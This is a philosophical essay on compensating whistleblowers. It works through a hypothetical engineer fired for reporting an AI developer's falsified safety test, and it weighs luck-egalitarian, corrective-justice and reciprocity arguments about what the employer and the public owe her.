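Spafford considers leaving out any loss that results from a violation of her rights, but finds this solution inadequate. A passer-by who merely declines to help may violate no right, and the same is true of a firm that prefers not to hire a known whistleblower. Much of the $400,000 that the engineer loses in lower pay could therefore still count against her. The solution also requires us to know what rights people have, which Spafford cannot assume because the chapter is part of an argument about whether anyone owns property at all. A court has less trouble because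 it can consult the contract and the statutes. But where the law allows the developer to fire her, her supporters would have to show that she has a moral right to keep her job.

Spafford's own proposal is to judge a choice by its expected results if everyone else then acted justly. If the developer acted justly, disclosure would cost the engineer little more than her $60,000 in legal fees. Even the disclosure that cuts the risk only to 9% would prevent more than eight times that amount in expected harm, so she would keep her full claim to compensation. The developer's decision to fire her would fail the same test.

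Spafford anticipates the worry that this is naive about how employers behave. In one example, Slice, a surgeon, could operate on a dying patient, but Patch, who ought to stitch the wound, is going golfing. Slice should not cut, because the patient would then die in agony. To allow for such cases, Spafford adds that people lose part of their claim only if their choice is also wrong given how others will actually behave. This condition protects Slice's claim without weakening the engineer's.

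Thaysen and Albertsen's case Imprudent suggests another way to handle the developer's role. A pedestrian called Imprudent sees a brick falling and foolishly walks under it. Benefactor pushes her clear and is hit instead. Benefactor has as good a claim to compensation as the rescuer in Brick, but Imprudent should pay, because she created the disadvantage. If the community paid instead, it would be subsidising recklessness. It should pay only if Imprudent cannot, just as a state might compensate an assault victim when the attacker has no money.

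Imprudent is a better guide than Brick to who should compensate the engineer, because the developer created the danger by falsifying the test. But Benefactor saves Imprudent from her own folly, whereas the engineer mainly saves strangers. A closer model would borrow Culpable from Redirection and make Culpable responsible for both the danger and the injury. Culpable's sloppy work sends a brick towards Victim, and Benefactor pushes Victim clear. The brick misses everyone, but Culpable, furious that people now know about the sloppy work, throws another at Benefactor and injures him.

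This model affects how much compensation is paid as well as who pays it. The limit on inefficient rescues protects innocent people from paying more than they would have lost without the rescue. If the engineer had cut the risk only to 9% and the public paid her in full, it would spend $1.26 million to avoid $0.5 million of expected harm. The developer cannot object on the same grounds, because it could have avoided most of the cost by not firing her. The most plausible version of the theory therefore limits her claim on the public to the expected harm she prevented, but lets her recover from the developer everything it made her lose. The limit would still apply to losses that nobody imposed on her, such as the cost of resigning from a job she could have kept.

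One remark about Imprudent seems to count against this. Thaysen and Albertsen say that Benefactor cannot complain of an unfair outcome that she knowingly brought about. If this applied to the engineer, she would have suffered an injustice but could not complain about it. However, they appear to be explaining only why Benefactor may rescue Imprudent, and may turn down payment, even though the resulting distribution is unjust. Elsewhere they say there is normally a decisive reason to offer rescuers compensation. But they do not explain why a knowing choice should rule out a complaint but not a claim to payment.

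### Rival accounts

Thaysen and Albertsen argue that the other luck egalitarian defences of compensating rescuers either cannot justify compensation for optional rescues or give too much for needlessly costly ones. One defence adapts G. A. Cohen's view that people should not be worse off because their tastes are expensive to satisfy. If the wish to rescue people counts as an expensive taste, the rescuer can claim the full cost of satisfying it, even when firemen were about to save the victim safely. Another adapts Dworkin's theory and covers only rescues that people are not free to refuse. Whistleblowers need a theory that avoids both faults, because a disclosure that ruins someone's career is often optional, and whoever pays will ask whether the whistleblower could have made it with a smaller loss.

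#### Eyal: only culpable choices forfeit a claim

Eyal would keep the standard principle but replace free choices with culpable ones, which are both free and at least somewhat wrong. Hero did nothing wrong by saving the baby while his own house burned, so his loss is unjust. People also do not forfeit a claim by making choices that are merely permissible. In Eyal's example, Acceptable stays in a county where an earthquake strikes once in a thousand years, although she could move to one where it strikes once in a million. By the same reasoning, the engineer does not weaken her claim by taking a job with a developer she knows is harsh with critics.

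Eyal's argument clearly covers optional disclosures. He describes Super Hero, whose burning house contains all his savings and the only copy of a novel he has worked on for 21 years. The baby next door is probably safe until the firemen arrive, but Super Hero goes through a burning passageway to put out the neighbour's fire. Eyal thinks Super Hero's claim to compensation is at least as strong as that of a man who saves a baby because it is plainly his duty. The engineer who gives up her career to cut a risk from 10% to 9% resembles Super Hero, and Eyal would probably let her claim compensation for the $760,000 loss that Thaysen and Albertsen would leave her to bear.

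They object that an inefficient rescue is seldom wrong, so Eyal's view requires full compensation for needless costs. Eyal suggests a possible reply in a footnote, where he writes that self-sacrifice leads to unjust disadvantage when it is truly heroic and not "merely unhelpful or carried to ...". Since a choice need only be somewhat wrong to be culpable, he could say that it is culpable to ignore an equally good confidential channel and expect other people to refund the extra $1.2 million. This reply works less well when there was no cheaper channel and the benefit was simply small, but in such cases it is not obvious that the engineer should go without compensation.

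Thaysen and Albertsen also call the revision ad hoc, because luck egalitarians are supposed to care about responsibility, not virtue. Eyal argues that the revision connects distributive justice with just punishment, since in both it is unjust for innocent people to suffer more than others. He also explains why giving Hero a prize would not be enough. A man who leaves his house while the risk to it still looks small has shown only modest courage and deserves only a modest prize, but he may still lose the house. A whistleblower who trusted her employer to behave decently may deserve less admiration than one who expected to be fired, though both lose $1.26 million.

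#### Temkin: comparative fairness

Larry Temkin thinks fairness depends on how people fare compared with others, taking into account what they morally deserve. Thaysen and Albertsen quote his suggestion that compensation is appropriate for people who are worse off because they did their duty, "or perhaps acted supererogatorily", in bad circumstances they did not create. The engineer did not create hers, since she did not falsify the test. Because Temkin says "perhaps", he leaves open whether compensation is appropriate for whistleblowers who had no duty to disclose.

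The objection is that bad circumstances explain why it is unfair for the engineer to be worse off than an equally brave person at another firm who never came across a false test, but not why it is unfair for her to be worse off than the colleague who saw the same results and said nothing. To explain that, Temkin has to appeal to her moral desert. Thaysen and Albertsen reply that this would require full compensation even for someone who chooses a needlessly painful way of saving a life, since that person has still done a good deed. With optional rescues, Temkin would have to say that the rescuer's loss is either always unfair or never unfair, and they find both answers implausible.

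But desert comes in degrees, so Temkin could say that the engineer deserves credit for warning the public and for bearing the costs this required, but not for bearing costs that helped nobody. He could then support compensating her for the necessary part of her loss but not the rest, whether or not the disclosure was optional. This is close to Thaysen and Albertsen's own answer, although the more weight Temkin gives to desert, the less his view depends on luck.

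#### Arneson: duty as a kind of forced choice

Luck egalitarians do not hold people responsible for choices that others force on them. In a passage that Thaysen and Albertsen quote, Richard Arneson considers extending this to choices made out of moral duty. If a person's act were morally required, he writes, "we might then view her choice as forced". Her resulting loss would then be bad luck, and she could claim compensation.

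This handles needless costs well. The engineer has a duty to warn the regulator, but not in the most expensive way, so nothing forces the extra cost on her. It handles optional disclosures less well. Suppose again that morality requires her to accept a loss of up to $200,000. If she would lose $150,000, she has to speak and can claim all of it back. If she would lose $1.26 million, she is free to stay silent and so can claim nothing if she speaks. The whistleblowers who sacrifice most would therefore get no compensation. A government could also avoid owing her anything by not promising compensation, because without a reliable promise she would have no duty to speak and so no claim.

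Arneson could avoid this by denying that any good act is optional. Thaysen and Albertsen reply that every good act would then be forced, and that it makes no sense to praise people for forced acts. But we do praise people for keeping a promise when it is hard to, even though they had to keep it. A better defence of Arneson is that he only suggested the idea tentatively. Spafford reports that Arneson also criticises luck egalitarians for denying compensation to a Mother Teresa figure who makes herself poor by helping others. Few people would say that she was only doing her duty, so Arneson seems to want to protect optional sacrifices too.

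#### Lippert-Rasmussen: moral fault

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on justice and luck, offers another way to protect rescuers, which is to judge fault morally as well as prudentially. The engineer was imprudent to risk $1.26 million, but she did nothing morally wrong. Her loss is therefore not her fault in the moral sense, whether or not she had a duty to speak.

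Thaysen and Albertsen do not discuss this proposal, but their objection to Eyal also applies to it. If only moral fault matters, a needlessly costly disclosure is usually blameless and would have to be compensated in full. The reply is to consider both prudence and moral reasons. The engineer is imprudent to accept a loss that the warning requires, but she has a moral reason that excuses her imprudence. If she passes over an equally good confidential channel, incurring the extra $1.2 million loss is imprudent and helps nobody, so she has no moral excuse and should bear that loss herself.

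Lippert-Rasmussen also distinguishes people who want to gamble from people who would rather have the average result for certain. Unlike a casino gambler, the engineer would presumably prefer the certain result. But this distinction only supports protecting her against unusually bad results, not compensating her for the average loss she expected.

#### Knight: the expected results of choices

Knight thinks people should receive the expected results of their choices, with good and bad luck evened out. He compares Stephanie, who buys solid shares and loses her home in a crash that had a 1% chance of ruining her, with Fiona, who sets fire to her own house. Standard luck egalitarians would leave both without help, but he would give Stephanie far more than Fiona. He would also help Steve, a steelworker who knew when he chose his career that his plant might close.

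If we count only the engineer's own interests, this works badly for her. Say she has a 70% chance of losing $1.26 million if she speaks out. Her expected loss is $882,000, so if she does lose the money, she receives only $378,000. If she keeps her job, she owes $882,000 to others. The more likely the loss is, the less she receives for it, and if it is certain, she is treated like Fiona. The rescuer in Brick, who knows that the brick will hit her, would get nothing. Thaysen and Albertsen wrote before Knight's article appeared, but this would be the natural objection for them to make.

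In a footnote, Knight says that readers who think justice should respond to the moral value of choices may take his numbers to measure that value instead of self-interest. He does not apply this reading to rescuers, but doing so is simple. In Brick, pushing the passer-by clear and standing still lead to the same total harm, so neither choice is worth more, and the rescuer should end up no worse off than if she had done nothing. If the engineer cuts the risk to 4%, her disclosure is worth $1.74 million more than silence, so she should end up no worse off than her silent colleagues, whether or not the disclosure was optional. If she cuts it only to 9%, disclosure is worth $760,000 less than silence, and she would have to bear that amount. Any needless cost would also lower the value of her choice and fall on her. Her share of the loss on this reading is the same as under the revised principle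 with expected harm.

But the $760,000 still depends on expecting the developer to punish her. An employer known for ruining its critics would make every disclosure look less worthwhile and so reduce what those critics could claim. Spafford proposes that the calculation assume a just employer instead. The same disclosure then costs her $60,000 in legal fees and prevents $500,000 of expected harm, which makes it worth $440,000 more than silence, and she does not have to bear any of the loss.

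## What the employer owes

The engineer lost most of her $1.26 million because the developer dismissed her and cancelled her shares after she went to the regulator. It could have kept her on and let her keep the shares. Luck egalitarians fit this into a theory about inequalities between people, but corrective justice deals more directly with what the developer did to her.

### The argument from corrective justice

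The argument has four steps:

1. The developer wronged the engineer by punishing her for her report.
2. The punishment caused her loss.
3. Whoever wrongfully causes a loss should repair it.
4. She did not give up her claim by foreseeing the punishment.

The first step, showing that the developer wronged the engineer herself, is easy where the law forbids retaliation. Elsewhere her supporters need a moral argument. Firing someone to keep a danger secret wrongs the public, but only the public gains a claim from that. A better argument is that the developer used its control over the engineer's income to punish her for something it had no right to forbid. A landlord who refuses to renew a tenant's lease because she called a fire inspector wrongs her in the same way, through his control over her home. If the developer had fired the engineer for poor work, she might have lost just as much, but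 she would have no claim of this kind.

In the second step, we find what the punishment cost her by comparing what she has now with what she would have had if she had spoken and the developer had left her alone. A career loss, by contrast, is measured against what she would have had if she had kept quiet. She would still have spent $60,000 on legal advice about her report, so the punishment caused $1.2 million of the loss. She may be able to claim the legal fees on another ground, because the developer made the report necessary by falsifying the test, just as someone who ruins his coat putting out a fire can reasonably ask the arsonist for a new one.

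The fourth step answers the argument from choice. If a woman testifies against a neighbour knowing he will smash her car windows in revenge, he still has to pay for them. If people lost their claim to compensation by foreseeing a wrong, anyone could avoid paying for harm by threatening it first.

Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, reports two ways in which philosophers of law separate corrective from distributive justice. Jules Coleman thinks corrective justice places a duty only on the wrongdoer, while distributive justice can also place duties on others, such as the state. Other writers add that a wrongdoer should repair the loss even if doing so upsets a just distribution. This second point supports the engineer's claim. An egalitarian might ask why anyone should pay her more than a million dollars when, on $220,000 a year, she is still richer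 than most people. But under corrective justice her employer should still repair the loss, just as a thief should return a rich person's watch.

### Does infringing a right create a duty to compensate?

Spafford argues against something close to the third step. Many philosophers accept what Spafford calls the compensation thesis, which holds that someone who causes another person a loss by infringing her right acquires a duty to compensate her for at least part of that loss, and that nobody else has this duty. The usual example comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a blizzard survives by breaking a window to get into an empty cabin. She was right to break in, but most people think she should pay the owner for the window.

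In Spafford's main counterexample, a computer glitch sends a man an email that appears to come from a woman he knows and gives him permission to do something. He does it, and she suffers a large loss. He has infringed her right, since she never consented, but no reasonable person would have doubted the email. Spafford argues that three claims cannot all be true: that the man wronged her, that the compensation thesis holds, and that an acceptable theory cannot make a blameless person bear the whole loss. Spafford rejects the compensation thesis and concludes that, because neither person is to blame, they should share the loss equally, though the man still owes her an apology.

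According to the paper, the thesis also conflicts with a plausible form of luck egalitarianism. A woman goes running in a safe part of a city, and a coyote that has just escaped from a zoo bites her. Her choice to run helped cause the injury, but she could not have foreseen it, so it would be unjust to make her bear the whole loss. If being blameless protects the runner, it should also protect the man who trusted the email.

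Neither argument applies to an employer that knowingly retaliates. The developer knew that the engineer had told the truth about the test and that cancelling her shares would cost her $500,000. On the form of luck egalitarianism that Spafford uses, people can lose their claim to an equal share when they are to blame for a foreseeable loss, so it does not protect the developer. Spafford also notes that theorists who already exempt blameless people from the compensation thesis avoid the argument. The engineer's supporters can therefore limit their third step to culpable wrongs without giving up anything they need.

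The arguments also apply when the employer makes an honest mistake. Suppose a jealous colleague forges records showing that the engineer sold trade secrets, and the developer investigates carefully before firing her. Spafford would spread her loss over everyone. In a country of 300 million people who started out equal, each would pay less than half a cent of a $1.2 million loss. Renée Jorgensen, whose work Spafford criticises, would have the blameless party who acted pay, because the victim did nothing to cause the loss. Spafford's answer seems fairer when that party is an individual, but less clearly so when it is a company, which chose how to investigate and can divide the cost among thousands of shareholders. If the developer refuses to make amends after learning of the forgery, that refusal is not an honest mistake.

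One of Spafford's replies applies to blameworthy as well as blameless cases. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued that the reason for a duty still applies after someone breaks it. For example, a passenger should pay her fare because it helps keep the buses running. If she forgets, she should post a cheque for the same reason. Spafford answers that every other passenger also has a reason to keep the buses running, so Gardner has not explained why she in particular should send the money. Similarly, suppose the developer should not have fired the engineer because people need to be able to report dangers safely. The state and rival developers share that reason, so Gardner's argument would not show why the developer in particular should compensate the engineer.

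But the developer had some reasons that nobody else had, even before it did anything wrong. It had promised the engineer shares in return for work, and she had done the work. When it cancels the shares, that promise still gives it a special reason to pay her. Spafford would rightly object if the developer's only special reason were that it had broken a duty, because Gardner has to prove that breaking a duty creates such a reason. The promise avoids this objection because it came before the breach. It supports her claim to the shares better than her claim to future wages, which the developer had not promised to keep paying.

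The same division appears in an argument that Spafford adapts from the philosopher Loren Lomasky, that victims should not bear the losses from an infringement when the person who committed it benefits. Spafford replies that someone else often benefits. In the engineer's case, the developer's owners keep the $500,000 in shares, but they gain little from her year without pay, since the developer has to pay a replacement. This also partly answers shareholders who object to paying for what executives did. They have no good reason to keep the $500,000. They have a better complaint about the other $700,000, but they can take it up with the executives, whom they can discipline more easily than she can.

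### How employment changes the case

The developer decided which tests the engineer ran, who saw the results, and whether staff could take a problem to anyone except their own manager. This authority mostly strengthens her claim, because it gave the developer control over much of the harm she risked by disclosing. According to *Principles for pandemics*, professional guidance on pandemics in England and Wales includes a principle of reciprocity, under which people who take on added burdens should receive support, such as protective equipment and training from their employers. A confidential channel to the board would similarly protect whistleblowers, and a developer that never set one up has less excuse when a worker is harmed for reporting a problem. But the developer may still legitimately move the engineer to another project for business reasons, even soon after her report, and she cannot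 claim compensation for every decision she dislikes.

The developer also controls the information. The regulator could not see its internal test records, so it needed an insider to reveal them. This makes it less likely that anyone could have given the same warning with less harm. The developer also holds the emails that would show why it fired her, which is a reason to make it prove that it had a legitimate reason rather than make her prove retaliation. The developer's control of information weakens her claim only if she revealed more than the warning required. If she had published the model's code along with the test results, the developer could fairly have disciplined her for publishing the code.

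Workers depend on their employers for a living, so dismissal is a powerful threat. *Stopping exploitation* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2021) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of people whose bargaining position is too weak for them to reasonably refuse unfair offers. An employer that makes a worker's wages conditional on her silence about a danger may be exploiting her in this sense. Her dependence is therefore a reason to compensate her, but it is a weaker reason in the engineer's case than in many others. A cleaner at the same company who reported a chemical leak might lose only $30,000 and then lose her home. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, argues that people with less power at work are likely to suffer more for whistleblowing and so have less of a duty to do it. If so, dependence is a better reason to pay the cleaner quickly than to pay the engineer more.

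Duties of loyalty and confidentiality count against compensation. Boot asks whether whistleblowing is at least a *pro tanto* wrong, which would need a justification. If the engineer wronged the developer by breaking a promise of confidentiality, the developer could describe her dismissal as a fair response. It might also demand money from her. The hiker was right to break into the cabin but should still pay for the window, so perhaps the engineer should pay for the developer's lost sales even if she was right to reveal the test.

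Few people would accept that, and there are two ways to avoid it. Some philosophers, whom Spafford calls specificationists, think that the cabin owner's right never covered a hiker who would otherwise die. Likewise, the engineer's promise may never have covered falsified safety tests, in which case she didn't break it. Specificationists have trouble explaining why the hiker should pay for the window, but they have no similar debt to explain in the engineer's case. The other way is to say that she did infringe the developer's right, but blamelessly. Spafford's argument against the compensation thesis then implies that she has no special duty to pay. So the argument, which first seemed to threaten her claim, helps her more than it helps the developer.

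Loyalty may still affect how she should report. As Kenyon summarises him, the philosopher Richard De George holds that a whistleblower should first tell her immediate superior and then try other internal procedures as far as is reasonable and safe. An engineer who did this gave the developer a chance to correct the test, so the developer can hardly accuse her of disloyalty. Kenyon objects that internal reporting suits people with long service and high status, while for others it may only warn managers whom to silence. A junior engineer who goes straight to the regulator for that reason should not lose her claim to compensation.

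### The employer's objections

#### She accepted the terms

The developer may say that the engineer agreed to its terms when she took the job. But according to the medical ethics paper *Balancing the duty to treat with the duty to family*, health workers implicitly consent only to risks inherent in their role. An infectious disease specialist may have consented to a higher risk of infection, but not to a risk of assault. By the same test, the engineer accepted that projects might fail, the share price might fall and the developer might dismiss her for poor work. Punishing her for an honest report is more like the assault, because a company can test its models without doing so.

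An explicit contract term is a harder case. Suppose the contract says in bold type that the developer will cancel the shares of anyone who contacts a regulator, and the engineer signs it after taking legal advice. She cannot claim to be surprised when she loses her shares. But the term makes it expensive for her to warn people who never signed the contract, and two parties have no right to agree to keep a third in danger. A builder cannot hold a worker to a promise to say nothing about a cracked beam in somebody else's house. If the developer had no right to impose the term, it cannot justly enforce it by taking her shares.

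#### It could have fired her anyway

In most of the United States, employment is "at will", meaning an employer may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. But being free to end a relationship without a reason does not make every reason acceptable. This holds even if, as the developer may say, the engineer had no right to the job and so lost nothing that belonged to her. The landlord had no duty to renew the lease, but he still wronged the tenant by refusing because she had called the inspector.

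At-will employment does affect the amount, because the original calculation assumed that without the disclosure the engineer would have stayed for six more years. Suppose that at the start of each year she had a 10% chance of losing the job for unrelated reasons, after which she would have gone straight to one paying $220,000. In the first year, she would have earned $292,000 on average. In the second year, she would have had an 81% chance of still being at the developer, so the average loss is 81% of $80,000, and the loss shrinks each year after that. Her lost pay over the six years comes to about $557,000 instead of $700,000. The risk of losing the job anyway reduces her claim for pay by about a fifth, but doesn't reduce her claim for shares she had already earned.

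#### Her pay already covered the risk

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that health workers should receive extra pay for the added risk of treating COVID-19 patients. They think this pay is due whether the work is part of professional duty or goes beyond it, and also if the duty lapses when governments fail to supply protective equipment. An employer could use the same idea to argue against compensating whistleblowers. If the engineer's $300,000 salary already included a payment for the risk of retaliation, she would be asking to be paid twice for the same risk.

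The engineer's salary probably did not include a payment for the risk of losing income by reporting a problem. AI developers pay engineers a lot because few people have their skills, and colleagues who never see a safety test may earn just as much. Any payment for the risk would also have been small. Suppose that each year one engineer in 500 discovers something she has to report and loses $1.26 million. A fair payment for that risk would be $2,520 a year, or $10,080 after four years, less than 1% of her loss.

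A developer with 1,000 engineers would spend $2.52 million a year on these payments, exactly what it would cost to fully compensate the two engineers who on average suffer the loss each year. Compensation is better for the engineers because the money goes to those who need it. It is also better for the public because it gives the developer a reason not to retaliate. By leaving whistleblowers alone, the developer would save $2.4 million in compensation and owe only the two engineers' legal fees, whereas it would save nothing if it had already made the payments.

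It also seems odd for an employer to pay workers in advance for the right to wrong them. A boxer's fee covers punches in the ring, but not a beating from the promoter. The risk Giubilini and Savulescu have in mind comes mainly from a virus, and no hospital could remove that risk entirely.

#### She helped to build the danger

The last objection is that the engineer earned good money from the model she now calls dangerous. On Michael Davis's complicity account, an employee is obliged to speak because she took part in the wrong. If taking part also weakened her claim to compensation, the whistleblowers with a duty to speak would be the ones with weaker claims.

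Complicity can weaken a whistleblower's claim to public compensation, because the public might object to paying someone who helped to endanger it. But it is a poor defence for the developer. Falsifying the test and firing the engineer were separate wrongs, and she had no part in the second. Even if she helped with the first, the developer has little reason to complain, because it told her to do it.

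The objection is stronger if she falsified the test on her own initiative, because a developer may fire people who fake safety results. Her later report to the regulator does not protect her from being fired for that. The best evidence of why she was fired is how the developer treated the others who worked on the false test. If it fired all five people involved, she lost her job for the falsification, but if it fired only her, the falsification was an excuse.

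### Doctors who caught Ebola

Some people think anyone who takes a risky job should live with the results, while others think people who take risks for the public deserve special care. Both ideas came up in a debate about Ian Crozier, an American doctor who caught Ebola in September 2014 while treating patients in Sierra Leone. *Distributive justice and the harm to medical professionals fighting epidemics* (Albertsen and Thaysen, 2017) cites a preliminary report that doctors in the West African epidemic were 21 times more likely than the general adult population to catch the disease, and nurses 32 times more likely. Crozier did not know these figures, but he knew that the work was dangerous and that he could have stayed at home.

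Under the standard luck egalitarian principle, Crozier has no stronger claim to treatment than an alpine skier with an equally serious injury. Albertsen and Thaysen reply, using the distinction from their earlier work on costly rescues, that the skier created an injury nobody would otherwise have had, whereas Crozier's work spared other people from infection. He would resemble the skier only if he could have foreseen that the clinic already had enough doctors. They add that ignoring responsibility altogether would not solve the problem, because the reckless skier would then have as strong a claim as Crozier.

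They also explain why it is not enough to treat Crozier out of charity. His patients have claims of both charity and justice, so he would come after them whenever there was not enough treatment for everyone. Whistleblowers would be in the same position if a public fund compensated them out of charity and then ran short of money.

Another solution is for the state to pay doctors' insurance premiums but not skiers'. Albertsen and Thaysen object that this is hard to justify if doctors and skiers are equally responsible for their choices. The engineer's case is easier under corrective justice, because the developer decides whether to retaliate and so should pay for any insurance against retaliation.

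People disagree about whether the risks health workers take should earn them priority for treatment. In interviews about Ebola described in *Ethics of emerging infectious disease outbreak responses*, 75% of participants wanted health workers to have priority for scarce experimental treatments, partly because of the risks they had run and partly because they could go on to save more lives. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* describes a consultation on critical care during the COVID-19 pandemic in which some participants accepted saving more lives as a reason for priority, but few accepted the risks health workers had run. Some pointed out that health workers already know the risks of their job.

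The second reason is a weak argument for compensation. A doctor who recovers can go back to the ward, but money does not put the engineer back where she could spot another false test, so the reason better supports giving her job back. The remark that health workers know the risks has more force against her, because whistleblowers usually know theirs too. But knowing about a risk does not commit people to accepting unlimited risk. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss the view that even a lifeguard, who must take more risks than other beachgoers, need not pull a swimmer from the mouth of a great white shark.

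The more important difference between Crozier and the engineer is that nobody decided he should catch Ebola. Infection is a risk of treating the disease, and if no one was at fault, either he or the public has to bear the cost. If his hospital had saved money by not buying masks, he could have claimed against the hospital. The engineer has an even stronger claim, because she is like a doctor whose hospital deliberately infects him for reporting an outbreak. Nobody would say that he had accepted this risk by practicing medicine. The Ebola debate is therefore a good guide to what the public owes people in dangerous work, but it understates what the developer owes the engineer.

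### The same disclosure without an employer

Suppose two outsiders reveal the same falsified test. A university researcher studies the developer's published figures and works out that they cannot be right. A journalist gets the test records from a source and publishes them. The developer files a baseless lawsuit against each of them, and each suit costs $60,000 to defend. The developer also ends the researcher's free access to its models and stops advertising in the journalist's newspaper, which then cuts her job.

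Both can claim the $60,000 from the developer, because nobody may use the courts to punish people for telling the truth. This claim does not depend on employment. They can also claim compensation if the developer lies about them and they lose work as a result.

The lost access and advertising are harder cases. The developer's motive is as bad as the landlord's, so if a bad motive alone made a refusal wrongful, the researcher and the journalist could claim for these losses too. But the developer had promised them nothing and had no authority over them. The researcher's living did not depend on free access, and the journalist depended on her newspaper, not directly on the developer. A researcher who earned most of her income from a yearly contract with the developer would be in a position much closer to the engineer's. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors for a similar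 reason.

The outsiders are better placed in one respect, because they owed the developer no loyalty and it cannot accuse them of breaking a promise to keep its secrets. The journalist also has her own employer, a newspaper that asked her to take the risk and sold the story. Under the principle of reciprocity, the newspaper should pay whatever legal costs she cannot recover from the developer, and it treats her badly if it makes her bear the loss of advertising.

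All three have the same claims where those claims don't depend on an employer's wrongdoing. On Thaysen and Albertsen's theory, a researcher who bears a loss to prevent a greater one is as much a rescuer as the engineer. The engineer's advantage is that she can name someone who wrongfully caused most of her loss.

### Dividing the $1.26 million

Some of the engineer's loss arose because other firms were wary of hiring her. We can estimate this part by subtracting what an ordinary dismissal would have cost her. Suppose an equally good engineer who lost her job in a round of cuts would have found another after six months, at $270,000 a year. In the first year she would earn $135,000, which is $165,000 less than before. Over the next five years she would lose $30,000 a year, or $150,000, bringing her total loss to $315,000. The whistleblower lost $700,000, so the other firms' wariness accounts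 for the remaining $385,000.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Why the developer might owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that any dismissal would have cost her | $315,000 | It wrongfully dismissed her |
| Shares | $500,000 | It wrongfully cancelled them |
| Legal fees | $60,000 | It falsified the test and made the report necessary |
| Further pay lost because other firms were wary | $385,000 | It forced her to look for work elsewhere |
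| Total | $1,260,000 | |

The developer clearly owes the first two amounts, which total $815,000. The claim for legal fees is a little weaker because the falsified test mainly wronged the public, but the developer is still the obvious party to pay for exposing it.

It is harder to decide who owes the $385,000, because that loss came from other firms' decisions not to hire her, and each firm may have had no duty to do so. If 20 firms turned her down, an equal share would be $19,250 each, but she could not show that any one of them would have hired her if she had stayed silent. But if firms agreed with one another to keep her out, they joined in the punishment and should share the cost.

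Without such an agreement, the developer should normally pay this amount too. The engineer needed nothing from the other firms until the developer fired her, and anyone in the industry could have predicted how those firms would react. The developer's obligation is even clearer if it also gave her a dishonest reference.

There is one exception. Suppose she had always planned to move to another firm after three years. Other firms' wariness would then have lowered her pay from the fourth year to the sixth even if the developer had treated her perfectly. At $50,000 a year, her dismissal did not cause $150,000 of her loss. She could still argue, as she does for her legal fees, that the developer made the report necessary by falsifying the test. But she paid those fees in order to make the report, whereas the $150,000 depends on what other firms decided years later. The developer has its best defence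 against this part of her claim, and if that defence succeeds, she will have to seek the money from the public.

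## What the public and other beneficiaries owe

Even a fair court might leave the engineer $150,000 short. The shortfall could be far larger if the developer went bankrupt before she won a judgment, or if the danger she reported broke no law and the developer was free to dismiss her for reporting it. To recover the rest, she would have to ask people who did nothing wrong to pay. Some would say these people owe her the money because they gained from her warning, and others because a society of equals should not let people fall into poverty for doing something everyone needs done.

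### Sharing the cost of a warning

Suppose a pipe bursts in your flat while you are out. A neighbour climbs in, shuts off the water and breaks his phone doing it. Most people would think you should pay for the phone, although you did not burst the pipe. He saved you thousands of dollars, and if you pay nothing, he bears the whole cost of help that benefited only you.

The argument from reciprocity holds that people who gain from someone's sacrifice should bear a fair share of the loss. Unlike corrective justice, it does not require a wrongdoer. It also differs from luck egalitarianism, because the beneficiaries owe their share even if the person who made the sacrifice is richer than they are.

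Suppose again that the engineer's report prevents $3 million of expected harm by cutting the risk of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%. The report costs her 42 cents for each dollar of benefit. If the accident would have cost fifty families $1 million each, each family gains $60,000 and owes her $25,200. If the loss would instead have been spread over 50 million people at a dollar each, each person gains six cents and owes her about two and a half cents.

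Reciprocity cannot require people to pay more than they gained, so a whistleblower's claim against the public has the same limit here as under Thaysen and Albertsen's theory.

The developer may be a beneficiary too. If it would have had to pay for the accident, her report saves it up to $3 million in expected damages. It then owes her something under reciprocity even if it broke no law, and the people who would have received those damages owe her less.

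### Anderson's carers

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects that luck egalitarians abandon people who give up pay to look after others. A woman who cares for small children or a sick parent usually earns nothing for it and has little time for a paid job. She may end up very poor, or dependent on a partner who can exploit or abuse her. Under the strictest version of the view, which Anderson attributes to Eric Rakowski, she has no claim to help because she chose her way of life. It would also let the state charge a wounded volunteer soldier for his rehabilitation, but not a wounded conscript.

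Anderson thinks milder luck egalitarians treat carers little better. She quotes John Roemer's account of Arneson and Cohen, in which society owes people "no compensation on account of their moral views". She calls this "egalitarianism for egoists alone". This view would also deny compensation to the engineer, who lost her job because of her moral views.

Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* replies that Anderson overlooks the moderate positions open to luck egalitarians and exaggerates their commitment to unregulated markets. Thaysen and Albertsen's distinction between creating a disadvantage and moving it could support such a position. A daughter who leaves her job to nurse her father can claim compensation because she takes on a burden that would otherwise fall on her brother or the state. The distinction helps parents less, because having a child creates a need for care that would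 not otherwise exist. The engineer is more like the daughter, since she did not create the danger.

This reply does not answer another of Anderson's objections. Luck egalitarians have to find out how people got into trouble before deciding whether to help, and she thinks these inquiries are intrusive and demeaning. The inquiries also give people a reason to present themselves as helpless. A whistleblower who had to show that she had no real choice would be pressured to play down the courage that others admire in her.

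Anderson's own view, which she calls democratic equality, is a form of relational egalitarianism. It holds that the aim of justice is for people to stand as equals, not to cancel the effects of luck. Two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. To stand as equals, people need certain goods, including food, shelter, medical care, education, a free choice of occupation and political rights. Citizens owe one another, even those who have been imprudent, access to enough of these goods throughout their lives. Once everyone has enough, Anderson is much less troubled by differences in income.

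Anderson argues that other people should pay because the economy is a system of joint production. Consumers in effect commission miners to dig metal for them, so they cannot tell an injured miner that his injury is his own affair because he chose the job. Carers also work for other people's benefit by raising future workers, doing housework that someone else would otherwise be paid to do, and freeing their relatives to earn. Anderson would first give a carer a share of her partner's income, and would consider a public subsidy if that were not enough to protect her from domination.

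### How far Anderson's view covers whistleblowers

Anderson's argument about miners extends most easily to people whose work is to find dangers. The public relies on the engineer's tests when it uses the developer's model. Users could hardly justify to her a rule that requires her to report the results honestly but lets her lose her home for doing so. The argument is weaker for an accountant who comes across a memo about the tests, because nobody asked her to look for it.

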